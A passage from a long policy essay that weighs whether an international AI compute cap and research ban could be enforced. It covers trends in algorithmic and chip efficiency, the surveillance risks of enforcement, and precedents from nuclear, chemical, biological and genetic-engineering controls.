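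Gundlach's experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP, however, and Epoch AI criticises the extrapolation to models some 100,000 times larger. MIRI's limit is also about 80 times higher than the level that Gundlach and colleagues take as typical of 2023. Developers under the cap would keep all the gains that transformers bring at 10^24 FLOP, and could find any new method whose benefits are detectable below that level. The study is a good reason to expect slower progress under a cap, but it doesn't show that progress would stop.

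#### Better data

Much of what researchers measure as better methods is really better data. Millidge (2025) argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, though he also saw signs that new algorithms were starting to matter more. In September 2026, Patel and Han described an experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* that separates the effects of model design and data. They compared GPT-2's design from 2019 with the much newer OLMo-2, and web pages that Reddit users had recommended with a far larger and more carefully filtered collection from 2025. The newer data accounted for most of the improvement. But the experiment was small, and they call it naive to conclude that the work on models mattered much less.

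This affects what a research ban has to cover. A ban that covered only training algorithms would still let a team filter web pages. However, much of the best data is expensive. Surge AI, which supplies training data made by people, had revenue of over $1 billion in 2025. A government could stop that kind of spending far more easily than it could stop someone from having an idea.

A small project shows how these sources of progress add up when models don't get bigger. Nanochat, a program for training small language models, can match GPT-2's performance for $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests a rough breakdown of this 600-fold saving:

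6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (more efficient use of the chips) × 8 (better data) = 600.

Excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, the saving is 100-fold in seven years, or about 1.9-fold a year. That is slower than most published estimates but faster than the 1.5-fold ceiling from Gundlach's small models. Companies were spending heavily on AI research during those years, so the rate probably overstates progress under a ban. Byrnes, who stresses that he is no expert on training language models, thinks core learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or by about 30% a year.

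### Cheaper chips

The price of computing is also falling. Astral Codex Ten puts the fall at 30% a year, which would make computing 35 times cheaper after ten years. The figure behind Byrnes's breakdown is a little lower, with a dollar buying 30% more computing each year, which gives a factor of 14. A cluster of 16 H100-equivalents that cost $500,000 in 2025 would cost between $14,000 and $36,000 in 2035. Under the same legal limit, many more people could afford one or a few clusters just below it.

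The gains from better chips and better methods multiply. If methods become three times as efficient each year and the price of computing falls 30% a year, so that a dollar buys 1.43 times as much, the cost of reaching a given capability falls 4.3-fold a year, or about two-million-fold over ten years.

Governments could probably stop progress in chips more easily than progress in algorithms, because a better algorithm may need only a few people, while a better chip needs design software, a factory and usually new machines to equip it. Three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, supply the main design software. Foundries give each designer the technical files needed to prepare a chip for their factories. Scher suggests that the software companies and foundries could refuse to work on forbidden designs, and inspectors could take apart finished chips to check their performance.

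Freezing chip progress would be difficult because people want better chips for many reasons besides training AI. Laptop makers are adding hardware that runs small AI models for tasks such as transcription, and the arithmetic that AI relies on is also useful in graphics and engineering. Regulators would have to include these products in the freeze or accept that they will slowly become better at training AI. Even under a freeze, computing could keep getting cheaper for a while as factories paid off their machines and owners sold used chips.

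### Many sites and ordinary devices

Developers can train a model on chips spread across several buildings. According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful decentralised training run by July 2026 used data-centre chips in several places and reached only about 0.1% of the scale of leading models. If "leading" means roughly the size of Grok 4, that is about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. This would still be half the level MIRI's agreement would ban and 50 times the level at which monitoring would begin.

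If someone linked many clusters of 16 H100s, each small enough to escape monitoring, and lost nothing to slow connections, sixty clusters costing about $30 million in total could reach 10^24 FLOP in a month. Matching the Grok 4 run within a year would take 2,500 clusters with 40,000 chips, which would be very hard to assemble without anyone noticing. The number of clusters needed depends heavily on g. After five years of progress at g = 3, ten would be enough, but at g = 1.2 it would still take about 1,000. In practice, slow connections would raise all these numbers, while better methods for distributed training would bring them back down.

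Phones and home computers are much worse for training because they have little memory and slow connections. Plan A estimates that training one leading model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. The Chinese government might just be able to organise this, as Astral Codex Ten notes, but not secretly.

That protection would also shrink. If the world has eight billion phones and computers (a round number for illustration), 5–10% of them is 400 to 800 million. After ten years at g = 3, about 7,000 to 14,000 devices could do the same job, no more than a large company or university owns. At g = 1.2, it would still take 65 to 130 million. This assumes that the new methods work as well on phones as in data centres, which they may not, since most would have been designed for data-centre chips.

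Consumer devices would also grow in number and power. Plan A suggests having manufacturers redesign consumer chips and putting a tradable cap on the output of ordinary ones. Neither measure would affect devices people already owned, so governments would have to act before the existing stock became dangerous.

### Models that are already public

Users of a model with public weights have a head start that no limit on training can remove. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten predicted that open models would match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos within 6 to 12 months if trends held. Anthropic or the US government had restricted the release of Fable and Mythos because of fears about hacking.

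Developers can also improve old models. They recently learned to turn ordinary language models into "reasoning" models through further training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this helped about as much as a tenfold increase in the computing used for the original training, though the resulting models cost much more to run. If researchers discovered another such technique after an agreement took effect, they could apply it to any public model.

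An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would need six months to reach MIRI's 10^23 FLOP limit on further training, so its owner could do a lot of lawful or undetected experimenting. Plan A would stop companies from publishing the weights of new models after 2030, but it wouldn't recall the old ones.

### AI systems that do AI research

A research ban works mainly by deterring human researchers, and AI systems may soon be able to do much of their work. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter claiming that the companies were close to fully automating AI research. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, examined the claim and found it uncertain but supported by some evidence. Under a simple forecast by METR, AI would automate more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. In one safety research project at Anthropic, the company's models improved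 performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar period of five to seven days.

It is less clear that this is speeding up progress. Anthropic's tests suggest that its Mythos models began a faster trend, but Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Automated researchers could run short of suitable training data, although Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that this would slow their progress without stopping it.

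Hidden teams could also run short of chips for experiments. If companies now use a tenth of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents for research, a hidden team with 16 would have about one hundred-thousandth of their computing power. Under Gan's square-root rule, it would work at roughly a 300th of their pace. AI assistants that made the team ten times as productive would raise that to a 30th, so it would need about 30 years to match one year of today's progress. But nobody has tested the rule at such extremes, and Barnett's study suggests that small teams do much better than the rule predicts.

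The danger is a feedback loop in which better AI systems find better methods, which make the systems better still. The loop speeds up if doubling research effort more than doubles the efficiency of the methods, and slows down if it less than doubles it. Epoch AI reports estimates above and below this threshold. Gundlach's results make a runaway loop less likely under a cap, because some of the gains would need larger training runs, though Epoch AI considers the evidence for this weak.

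AI systems that do research are easy to copy and, if they run on consumer hardware, much harder for inspectors to find than human researchers. But Scher observes that constantly monitoring an AI system raises fewer legal and moral objections than constantly monitoring a person. A government could require every declared copy to keep a complete record of its work, though this wouldn't help with undeclared copies. MIRI proposes a halt before such systems exist, which may be possible for only a few more years.

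### A century or fifteen years?

Participants in a 2026 online discussion disagreed about how soon someone could train a superintelligence on a laptop. One side thought governments could delay this for a century or more by holding back both chips and research. The other expected ordinary hardware to become a serious problem within 10 to 15 years, or possibly sooner if there were a theoretical advance.

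Nobody knows how much computing a superintelligence needs, but the Grok 4 run can stand in for it. For the home computer in the first section to complete that run in one year, methods and hardware together would have to improve 16-million-fold:

| Combined improvement a year | Time until the home computer can match the Grok 4 run in a year |
|---|---|
| 1.18-fold | 100 years |
| 1.4-fold | 49 years |
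| 3-fold | 15 years |
| 4.3-fold (methods at 3, cheaper chips at 1.43) | 11 years |

The shorter estimate is therefore reasonable if progress continues at about its historical pace, and the longer one is reasonable if governments slow progress to less than 20% a year. The two sides disagree mostly about whether governments could slow it that much.

Scher guesses that criminalising the research would cut effort to 1–10% of its earlier level. If progress follows the square root of effort and methods would otherwise improve threefold a year, g falls to between 1.12 and 1.41. With no progress in hardware, the home computer would then catch up in roughly 50 to 150 years. If methods would normally improve tenfold a year, the lower end of that range drops to 23 years. On these figures, the limits could last a century, but only if governments also stop progress in chips and the ban works well.

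People who expected a shorter time argued that a laptop is an unnecessarily strict test, since a cluster 100 or 1,000 times as powerful might still look ordinary. They said that in 15 years an animation studio's computers, or any other serious cluster, might be able to train today's leading models. Defenders of the longer estimate replied that a government could stop people from buying $1 million worth of advanced hardware without watching everyone, or could let such hardware run only signed code.

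They also argued that scarce chips would prevent many discoveries. Comments on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now*, an older forum post, make this case in detail. Researchers found most algorithmic advances by trial and error, and they might never have run some of those experiments if each had cost twice as much. On this view, g is high partly because computing became cheap, so a freeze on chips would lower it even without a research ban. The same comments still concede that hardware restrictions alone would eventually fail.

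#### The nuclear comparison

Defenders of the longer estimate claimed that international nuclear controls had already held back research into cheaper ways of making weapons. A critic objected that basic research on enriching uranium with lasers, which began in the 1970s, is legal almost everywhere. Scientists publish freely on new lasers and ways to separate atoms, and the authorities would probably step in only if someone tried to build a working enrichment system. So far laser enrichment seems to cost at least as much as using centrifuges. That may be due more to physics than to regulation, and nobody has proved that a cheap method is impossible.

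The main defender of the longer estimate accepted this description and thought a similar approach would work for AI. General work in computer science would continue undisturbed, but the authorities would visit anyone who tried to publish a method that made training twice as efficient. This would probably deter companies, though small improvements and unrecognised discoveries would still get through.

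#### A different kind of AI

The estimates of g describe gradual improvement of one family of methods. Byrnes expects a different kind of AI to eventually replace today's language models. This AI wouldn't depend on huge collections of training data, and it would need very little computing to go from a random starting point to human-level ability. The human brain learns on about 20 watts, which is some reason to take this seriously, although evolution had already supplied part of the brain's ability.

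He argues that researchers usually get close to the best an approach can do soon after adopting it. If so, most large gains in efficiency come from changing to a new approach. He reads the modest improvement in learning algorithms since 2018 as support for this, though not strong support. His view implies that limits on FLOP might weaken slowly for decades and then fail all at once. It also implies that experiments with the new approach would need little compute, so its inventors could improve it quickly without large clusters.

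Others reply that such an approach would still need industrial investment at some point. One participant was about 85% confident that ending large-scale investment would be enough to prevent superintelligence, and thought independent researchers were unlikely to build it soon. The history of language models fits this reply fairly well. Eight people designed the transformer with little hardware, but large companies took years to turn it into today's leading systems. The kind of AI Byrnes expects would be an exception almost by definition, since it would need neither the data nor the chips that those companies' investment paid for.

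A ban could still make the discovery less likely. If unrestricted research had a 5% chance each year of finding such an approach, the chance of a discovery within 30 years would be 79%. If the ban drove away enough people to cut the yearly chance to 0.5%, the 30-year chance would fall to 14%. These rates are invented, and a theorist who needs only paper and a small computer is harder to deter than a company.

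A ban would also give governments less warning of progress, because no companies would be turning new ideas into products and giving impressive demonstrations. Specialists who followed the theory might recognise that most of the main ideas had been worked out, but only if people were still publishing them.

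## Would enforcement require a surveillance state?

As methods improve and chips get cheaper, a regime has to watch smaller machines, which far more people own. Some critics expect enforcement to lead to governments watching everyone, and expect whoever holds that power to keep it.

### From chip control to tyranny

One critic, who advised the US government on AI chip export controls, argues that anyone who controlled the world's supply of computing would have great power. The controls would have to be severe and would cover a resource that most industries need. Leaders could use them to make their rule permanent, especially if democracies were already weakening. The critic thinks this danger is probably greater than the one the controls would reduce, and that a permanent tyranny could plausibly be worse than no future at all.

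The critic rejects the usual comparison with uranium because AI chips are a general-purpose technology, so strict controls on them would affect every user. The critic still accepts some export controls and identity checks on customers, because the danger grows as the rules get stricter.

Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, doubts that governments could agree on a worldwide pause, and thinks it would do more harm than good even if they could. In her view, a global government strong enough to enforce it would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. She doesn't argue this in detail but refers readers to Matthew Barnett (not Peter Barnett of MIRI), who reasons as follows in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023):

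1. A country that broke the pause could become immensely rich. Governments have failed to close tax havens, where the reward for breaking ranks is much smaller, so a long pause would probably need a world government.
2. Training keeps getting cheaper. Human-level AI might eventually take only 10^24 FLOP, which cost about $1 million in 2023. Even if a ban made hardware 11 times as expensive, falling prices might cancel the increase within a decade.
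3. Methods improve mostly through small experiments and published ideas, so stopping that progress would mean policing what people normally regard as free speech.
4. After a few decades, therefore, perhaps only a global police state could keep the pause going.

To show what enforcing a pause might involve, Matthew Barnett quotes a scene by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which everyone wears a necklace with cameras and microphones. Software watches the recordings for suspicious behaviour, and officials can send a police unit. Barnett thinks the damage could outlast the pause, as East Germans still vote differently from West Germans decades after reunification. He calls his conclusion uncertain and doesn't accuse supporters of a pause of wanting a police state. He would prefer a police state to an AI catastrophe that was clearly imminent, but he doesn't think the evidence for one is strong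 enough.

The second step is the weakest, because it assumes chips keep improving during a ban. Supporters of a long halt agree that governments would need drastic measures once a laptop could train a superintelligence, but they think limits on chips and research could keep laptops from becoming that capable for a very long time. They also expect that in any world that agreed to such limits, AI research would acquire a stigma like that of nuclear weapons, so few people would try it at home. Critics reply that many more people want to improve AI than want to improve bombs. If the stigma faded, enforcement would depend more on the police.

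### Alexander's comparison with drug controls

In a July 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander answered the surveillance objection by comparing Plan A's chip rules with American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Drug factories and pharmacies register with the government and accept inspections. Pharmacies must also protect their stock from theft and enter each sale in a database that doctors can search. Under Plan A, chip factories, large buyers and data centres would have similar duties, and data centres would publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs.

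The drug rules greatly irritate doctors and patients, and they cause missed prescriptions and occasional severe shortages. But a month's supply of Xanax costs only $14, and hardly anyone would call the system a dictatorship. Chip factories should be easier to regulate than drug factories because there are fewer of them and larger companies own them. Alexander guesses that chip prices would rise by a few percent. If computing gets 30% cheaper every year, a 5% increase would offset less than two months of that decline.

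He separates the direct burden of a rule from the burden of enforcing it. The ban on cocaine led to police raids without warning, street searches and drug cartels. Whether chip controls would resemble that ban or the rules for prescription medicine depends on how many people tried to evade them. Medicine rules also still mostly work when some Adderall reaches people without a prescription. MIRI's limits could fail if a few thousand chips went missing, so enforcement might have to be much stricter than a pharmacy inspection.

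The drug database also shows how officials can find new uses for records. Oregon's law required the police to get a court order before searching the state's prescription records. When the federal Drug Enforcement Administration demanded records using subpoenas that no judge had approved, Oregon went to court. In 2017 a federal appeals court sided with the agency because federal law overrode the state's protection. A chip registry would contain less intimate information than prescription records, but the police, tax collectors and spies could still want to know who rents computing and for what.

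Alexander points out that the United States adopted several comparable chip rules in January 2026 and almost nobody objected. Besides the customer checks and independent testing described earlier, sellers must certify that the sites receiving the chips are physically secure and that buyers won't disclose the weights of models trained on the chips without informing the US government. This is good evidence that companies can tolerate such paperwork, but weaker evidence about freedom at home, because the rules are conditions for selling certain chips to China and American buyers don't have to meet them.

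#### The costs he accepts

Alexander concedes that Plan A would raise the regulatory burden on the chip industry from about average for an American industry to around the 95th percentile. These figures are guesses, and a chip expert he consulted thought the industry would start from the 20th percentile. Governments might also have to tax consumer hardware for a while if production grew very quickly.

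The drawback Alexander takes most seriously is the end of new open-weight models after 2030. People can run an open model on their own hardware, modify it and use it in private, and no government can censor it by putting pressure on one company. He notes that such models might disappear anyway. The latest ones cost over $100 million to train, and a company that had spent $10 billion on a model might not want to give it away.

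Plan A would require companies to publish their methods instead of their weights, so that any company with enough chips could build a similar model. The AI Futures Project predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute. Alexander is less optimistic, because a government could ban open weights without requiring companies to publish their methods. The United States could also order foreign companies to block American users, and in his experience such companies always comply.

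Ending open models would also push people towards services that can read their conversations. After a mass shooter killed eight people in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account months earlier. About a dozen employees had discussed whether to alert the police, but the company decided not to. Alexander uses the case to argue that AI users are already under surveillance, and that Plan A would reduce that surveillance by forbidding companies to keep data from consumer AI services. That prohibition would protect privacy only if governments adopted it along with the chip rules.

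### Who controls a locked computer?

Drug controls have no equivalent of signed software, which keeps restricting a chip after someone has bought it. Supporters of the $1,000 rule described earlier say it would hardly change anyone's life, since phones and game consoles already work this way. One critic at first thought the rule would be drastically more invasive than nuclear inspections, because it would limit what far more people could do. The critic later accepted that the important freedoms would survive if unrestricted ordinary processors stayed on sale and only a few chipmakers had to comply, but still saw a meaningful difference between a lock that a company chooses to sell and one that the law requires, particularly when buyers can choose an unlocked product instead of the company's locked one.

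The argument dates from the early 2000s, when Microsoft, Intel and other companies promoted "trusted computing", a design in which a PC could prove to outsiders what software it was running. Anderson (2003), in *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, called the companies' definition of security controversial because it meant that software makers could trust the machine, while its owner might want something quite different.

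Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, called the design "treacherous computing". He explained in *Can You Trust Your Computer?* (2002) that the computer would hold keys its owner couldn't see, and its programs would keep downloading new rules. Owners who refused the new rules would lose some of the computer's functions. Microsoft or the US government could order every computer not to open a document it disliked. An employee might be unable to show a reporter proof of a crime, because the reporter's computer wouldn't display the file. That example matters for AI controls because they depend heavily on whistleblowers.

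By 2015, Stallman thought the security chips in PCs had failed to let outside services check what software a computer was running. He withdrew that assessment in 2022 because newer chips could do it. He also found that some banking apps refused to run on a modified version of Android. No law forbids modifying Android, but people who do may lose access to services that check for the official version.

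*The Coming War on General Computation* (Doctorow, 2011) explains why locks tend to become more intrusive. Engineers can build a car without a hands-free phone, but they can't build a general-purpose computer that runs every program except one. They can only add software to a normal computer that monitors its owner and blocks the forbidden program. Legislators then have to stop people from removing that software or telling others how to. Copyright law followed this pattern after a 1996 treaty, and Doctorow thinks it did little to stop copying.

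These criticisms apply much more strongly to laptops than to data centres. People who rent a cloud server already use a machine that somebody else controls, so a signature check on its chips would take little freedom away from them. A laptop may hold its owner's letters, photographs and political writing, and the owner may have no other computer.

### Three levels of intrusion

How much surveillance a regime needs depends mainly on which machines it covers.

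| Scope | Whom officials would watch | What they would record |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres only | Chip factories, data-centre owners and their large customers | Where the chips are, who rents them and the size of each training run |
| All chips above about $1,000 | Also universities, film studios, small companies and many gamers | Who owns each chip and which programs they submit for approval |
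| All computers | Everyone with a phone or laptop | Potentially every program a person writes or runs |

#### Data centres only

Officials would mostly deal with companies, which already accept audits and safety inspections. The officials could abuse their position by leaking trade secrets, favouring one developer or cutting off computing for a newspaper that criticised them. Cloud companies can already cut off customers, but these officials could do it at every large data centre at once.

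Ordinary people could still lose privacy, because their chatbot conversations take place in data centres. If existing models became capable of serious AI research, MIRI's inspectors would have to monitor what people used them for. Re-running sampled jobs also requires the operator to keep the data for a time, which conflicts with Plan A's aim of keeping no data from consumer services. Inspectors could reduce the conflict by choosing samples quickly and letting the operator delete the rest. The sealed room described earlier would also help by keeping inspectors from seeing the conversations.

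#### All chips above a price

A chip can check a program's signature without connecting to the internet or reporting anything, so signature checks don't have to involve surveillance. Enforcement would involve surveillance if owners had to submit their own programs for approval, renew a licence every few days or prove where the chip is. A location check on a gaming card could show roughly where its owner lives.

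This kind of control wouldn't affect messaging or word processing, which run on the ordinary processor. The authority would mainly gain the power to decide which AI models people could run at home. China already requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and with control over signatures it could enforce the same rule on private hardware.

Some hobbyists build home servers from old data-centre equipment and fear losing them. One would accept restrictions only on machines too powerful to run from a household socket, provided the limit rose as technology improved. A typical American socket supplies up to 1,800 watts and an H100 uses up to 700, so this test would exempt about two H100s. MIRI's limit of 16 H100s is higher today. But if methods improved threefold a year, keeping that limit equivalent would mean lowering it to two H100s in about two years and further after that,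 while the hobbyist wants it to rise.

Chipmakers would also design products just below any limit, as Nvidia did after the first US export rules, and regulators would be tempted each time to widen the definition of a restricted chip. A rule for data-centre chips could slowly expand to cover most powerful hardware without any legislature voting for the change.

#### All computers

At this level the critics' description is fair. An authority that had to approve all software could refuse to approve private messaging or any program that hid a user's identity. Doctorow reported that when PC makers introduced signed start-up software, human rights activists feared repressive governments might approve only operating systems with hidden surveillance tools.

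Old computers without locks would still work, so officials would have to collect or isolate them. According to Stallman, proposed US laws in the early 2000s would have required the locks and banned older computers from the internet.

Even very accurate monitoring of personal devices would produce many false accusations. If software watched eight billion phones and computers and wrongly flagged one in 10,000 each year, police would have to investigate 800,000 innocent owners. The same error rate across 30,000 data centres would produce about three false flags a year.

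Governments would need this level of surveillance only if they chose to keep enforcing the limits after ordinary computers became powerful enough for dangerous AI research. They could instead write into the agreement that its controls may never cover home computers. The regime would then work only until home computers caught up, and the safety work would have to be finished before that happened.

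### Safeguards

Divided keys are the most developed technical safeguard. If a shutdown needed both American and Chinese signatures, neither government could use it alone against the other. But this wouldn't protect citizens from their own government, and the two governments might agree to help each other against dissidents. A country could also divide authority at home, for example by requiring both an agency and a judge to approve cutting off a customer. Under Plan A, both Congress and the president would have a say over the speed of AI development.

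A narrow mandate would let inspectors record only what they need, such as chip numbers and the size of training runs. The law could forbid them to give this information to the police and require them to delete it after a fixed time. Independent courts could hear appeals from people who lost access to computing. The courts would protect Americans better than Chinese citizens, since Chinese courts can't strike down laws.

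The US government's collection of phone records shows how slowly safeguards such as courts, legislatures and expiry dates can work. A section of the Patriot Act of 2001, which had an expiry date, let officials obtain business records for terrorism investigations. From 2006 a secret court allowed the National Security Agency to use that section to collect records of Americans' calls in bulk. The public found out only in 2013, through a leak. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended it. The section expired in 2020, after several renewals.

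A sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date unless legislators renew it, may also fail to end an AI pause. Matthew Barnett expects governments to extend a temporary pause by default, because nobody knows how to prove that an advanced system is safe. He cites Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear energy in 2011, which became part of a complete phase-out. A long pause would also build up an overhang, which would make ending it look more dangerous every year. Belrose expects the decision to lift a pause to become a culture war with little connection to the state of safety research.

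If renewal failed, on the other hand, the limits could end suddenly, whether or not anyone was ready. Legislators could partly avoid this dilemma by giving the limits and the surveillance powers different expiry dates. The FLOP limit might last until they repealed it, while the power to search customer records would expire every two years unless renewed. Losing the search power would make cheating easier but wouldn't immediately start a race.

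### Power without restrictions

The critics' case also depends on what would happen without a regime. Alexander expects an unrestricted race to end with one company far ahead. It might dominate its market as Google dominates search, but its AI would do most of the world's paid work. The company would then receive most of what workers now earn. Its government might take it over or share control with it, or the company might overthrow the government. Ordinary people would have little influence in any of these cases. Plan A is supposed to prevent this by holding back the leaders until 10 to 15 companies in several countries have about equally good AI.

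Belrose thinks a pause could itself concentrate power. If chips kept improving while training stopped, capabilities could jump suddenly when the pause ended, and one or a few AI systems might gain immense power. This is a stronger objection to a temporary halt that leaves chip production alone than to Plan A, which raises its ceiling gradually.

A fair comparison has to include the risk of dictatorship both with and without an enforcement regime. Suppose that unrestricted AI has a 20% chance of destroying humanity and a 10% chance of producing a permanent dictatorship, and that a regime would lower the first to 10% but raise the second to 15%. If both outcomes are equally bad and can't happen together, the regime lowers the total risk from 30% to 25%. If it raised the chance of dictatorship to 25% instead, it would do more harm than good. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates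 of the real ones. But a regime limited to data centres, with working courts and a public record of what inspectors do, would probably add much less to the risk of dictatorship than one that covered every computer.

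## How long have past bans on technology lasted?

Governments and scientists have restricted dangerous technologies many times, for periods ranging from months to decades. In the 1970s biologists stopped some genetic engineering experiments for about eight months, while the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons has been in force since 1970. How long a treaty lasts doesn't show how well countries obey it, because a country can stay in a treaty for decades while secretly breaking it.

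### Nuclear weapons

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has 191 members. It recognises five nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), which promise to pursue disarmament, and forbids the other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. SIPRI (2026), a Swedish institute that studies arms control, counts nine today, with about 12,187 warheads. Between 31 and 38 countries have started or considered a weapons programme, and most gave it up. The treaty was not the only reason, since some, such as South Korea and Taiwan, gave up partly under American pressure.

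Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mainly track nuclear material. Countries without nuclear weapons declare their uranium and plutonium, and inspectors check the records using their own measurements, seals and cameras. After the Agency missed Iraq's secret programme, it drew up an Additional Protocol in 1997 that gives inspectors access to more places, but only in countries that adopt it.

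Four countries have built their first nuclear weapons since 1970. India and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and South Africa joined only after dismantling its six bombs. North Korea is the only member that broke the treaty's rules and built a bomb. In 1992, within months of their first visits, inspectors found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. It announced its withdrawal in 1993, then suspended the withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. When it finally left in January 2003, it claimed that it had to give only one more day of the three months' notice that the treaty requires. It tested a bomb in 2006 and now has about 60 warheads.

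Inspectors caught North Korea early, but 14 years of talks, aid and sanctions failed to stop it. MIRI's draft agreement has a stricter exit clause, but a government that wants to leave to build forbidden AI has little reason to obey it.

Military force has a mixed record too. Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025. The attacks damaged Iran's equipment but left other governments knowing less about what remained. SIPRI concludes that the attacks led to the end of continuous monitoring there. By November 2026, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026), members of Iran's parliament were discussing whether to leave the treaty.

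The treaty's political support is also weakening. In May 2026 its review conference ended without agreement for the third time in a row, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the conference's president called this "disastrous for this regime". The treaty still legally binds its members, and the next review is in 2031. The UN's disarmament chief warned the nuclear powers that they could not neglect their own obligations and expect other countries to meet theirs. An AI regime that let the United States and China keep the best systems would probably draw the same complaint.

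#### Limits between the United States and Russia

The NPT mostly restrains countries that never had nuclear weapons. An AI treaty would have to restrain the two leading countries, so the limits that Washington and Moscow placed on each other are a closer precedent. These limits began in 1972 and continued through a series of agreements, most of which had end dates.

The last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons was New START, signed in 2010. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and up to 18 inspections a year of the other's sites, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026). Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the war in Ukraine prevented them from resuming. The two countries then relied largely on their own intelligence. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving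 their strategic weapons without a treaty limit for the first time since 1972, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

President Trump said he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of an extension, but no negotiations were under way at the time, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026). He also wants to include China, which has about 620 warheads and objects that the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Trump, Xi and Putin agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks, but agreeing on that need doesn't commit them to warhead limits.

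### Chemical and biological weapons

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but let countries keep making them. Italy used poison gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Iraq used it against Iran and its own Kurds in the 1980s. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bars its 193 members from developing, making, keeping or using chemical weapons and requires them to destroy any they have. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons supervised the destruction of all declared stocks, about 72,000 tonnes. The United States finished last, in 2023, eleven years after the latest deadline the treaty allowed.

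These inspectors also visit ordinary chemical factories, and any member can demand a challenge inspection. The Organisation's executive council can stop the visit only by a three-quarters majority vote within 12 hours, so a visit is far harder to block than under MIRI's draft. Yet no member has ever demanded a challenge inspection. A government that asks for one may have to reveal its intelligence sources, may embarrass itself if inspectors find nothing, and invites a similar demand in return.

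Syria shows that a member can cheat under inspection. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. By 2016 inspectors appeared to have eliminated its programme, but investigators later found that Syria had used chemical weapons several times since 2014. The other members took away its vote in 2021. Syria promised full cooperation only in 2025, after the Assad government fell.

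Russia said in 2017 that it had destroyed its last stocks of chemical weapons. The following year, someone poisoned a former Russian spy in England with Novichok, a nerve agent first developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it. Such an attack takes only a few grams, so inspectors who can account for thousands of tonnes may still miss an amount that small.

#### A ban without inspectors

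The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and has 190 members. It bans the development, production and possession of biological weapons but has no inspectorate. Talks on creating one collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, and SIPRI reports that members ended 2025 deadlocked over how to strengthen the treaty.

The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on weapons that included anthrax, plague and smallpox. When anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but learned the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President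 Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

This case should lower expectations of whistleblowers. If 30,000 people worked on the programme for 15 years before Pasechnik defected, that is one defection in 450,000 person-years. The earlier example of a secret AI project with 200 staff assumed at best one leak in 1,000 person-years. At the Soviet rate, the project's chance of leaking within five years would be well under 1%. The rate elsewhere would probably be higher, because many Soviet workers didn't know what their work was for and few could leave the country, but a secret military laboratory could copy both conditions.

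### Genetic engineering and cloning

In July 1974, eleven leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried mainly about bacteria carrying new toxins, resistance to antibiotics or genes from cancer viruses. Historians know of no clear violation, although nobody inspected laboratories. The field was small, and its members depended on a few public funders and on one another's good opinion.

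The moratorium ended in February 1975, when some 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to let most of the work resume under safety rules. Researchers would do riskier experiments in more secure laboratories and use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the lab. In 1976, the US government turned these rules into formal guidelines for the research it funded, then relaxed them as experience suggested that the danger was small. In at least one breach, in 1977, scientists in San Francisco racing to clone the insulin gene used genetic material that officials hadn't yet approved.

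The pause gave biologists time to agree on precautions, as intended, but it provides little evidence about whether a ban could last decades. It ended quickly because biologists were already close to having a safer way to work, using weakened bacteria, and alignment researchers have no equivalent.

Human cloning became a practical question in 1997, when Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep. Dozens of countries have since banned the cloning of people, and the UN General Assembly condemned it in a non-binding declaration in 2005, but no international body checks for violations. Researchers in China had cloned monkeys by 2018, which removed part of the technical barrier, yet nobody has shown credible evidence of a cloned child. Few people seem to want one, since cloning animals often ends in miscarriage or deformity and infertile couples have safer options.

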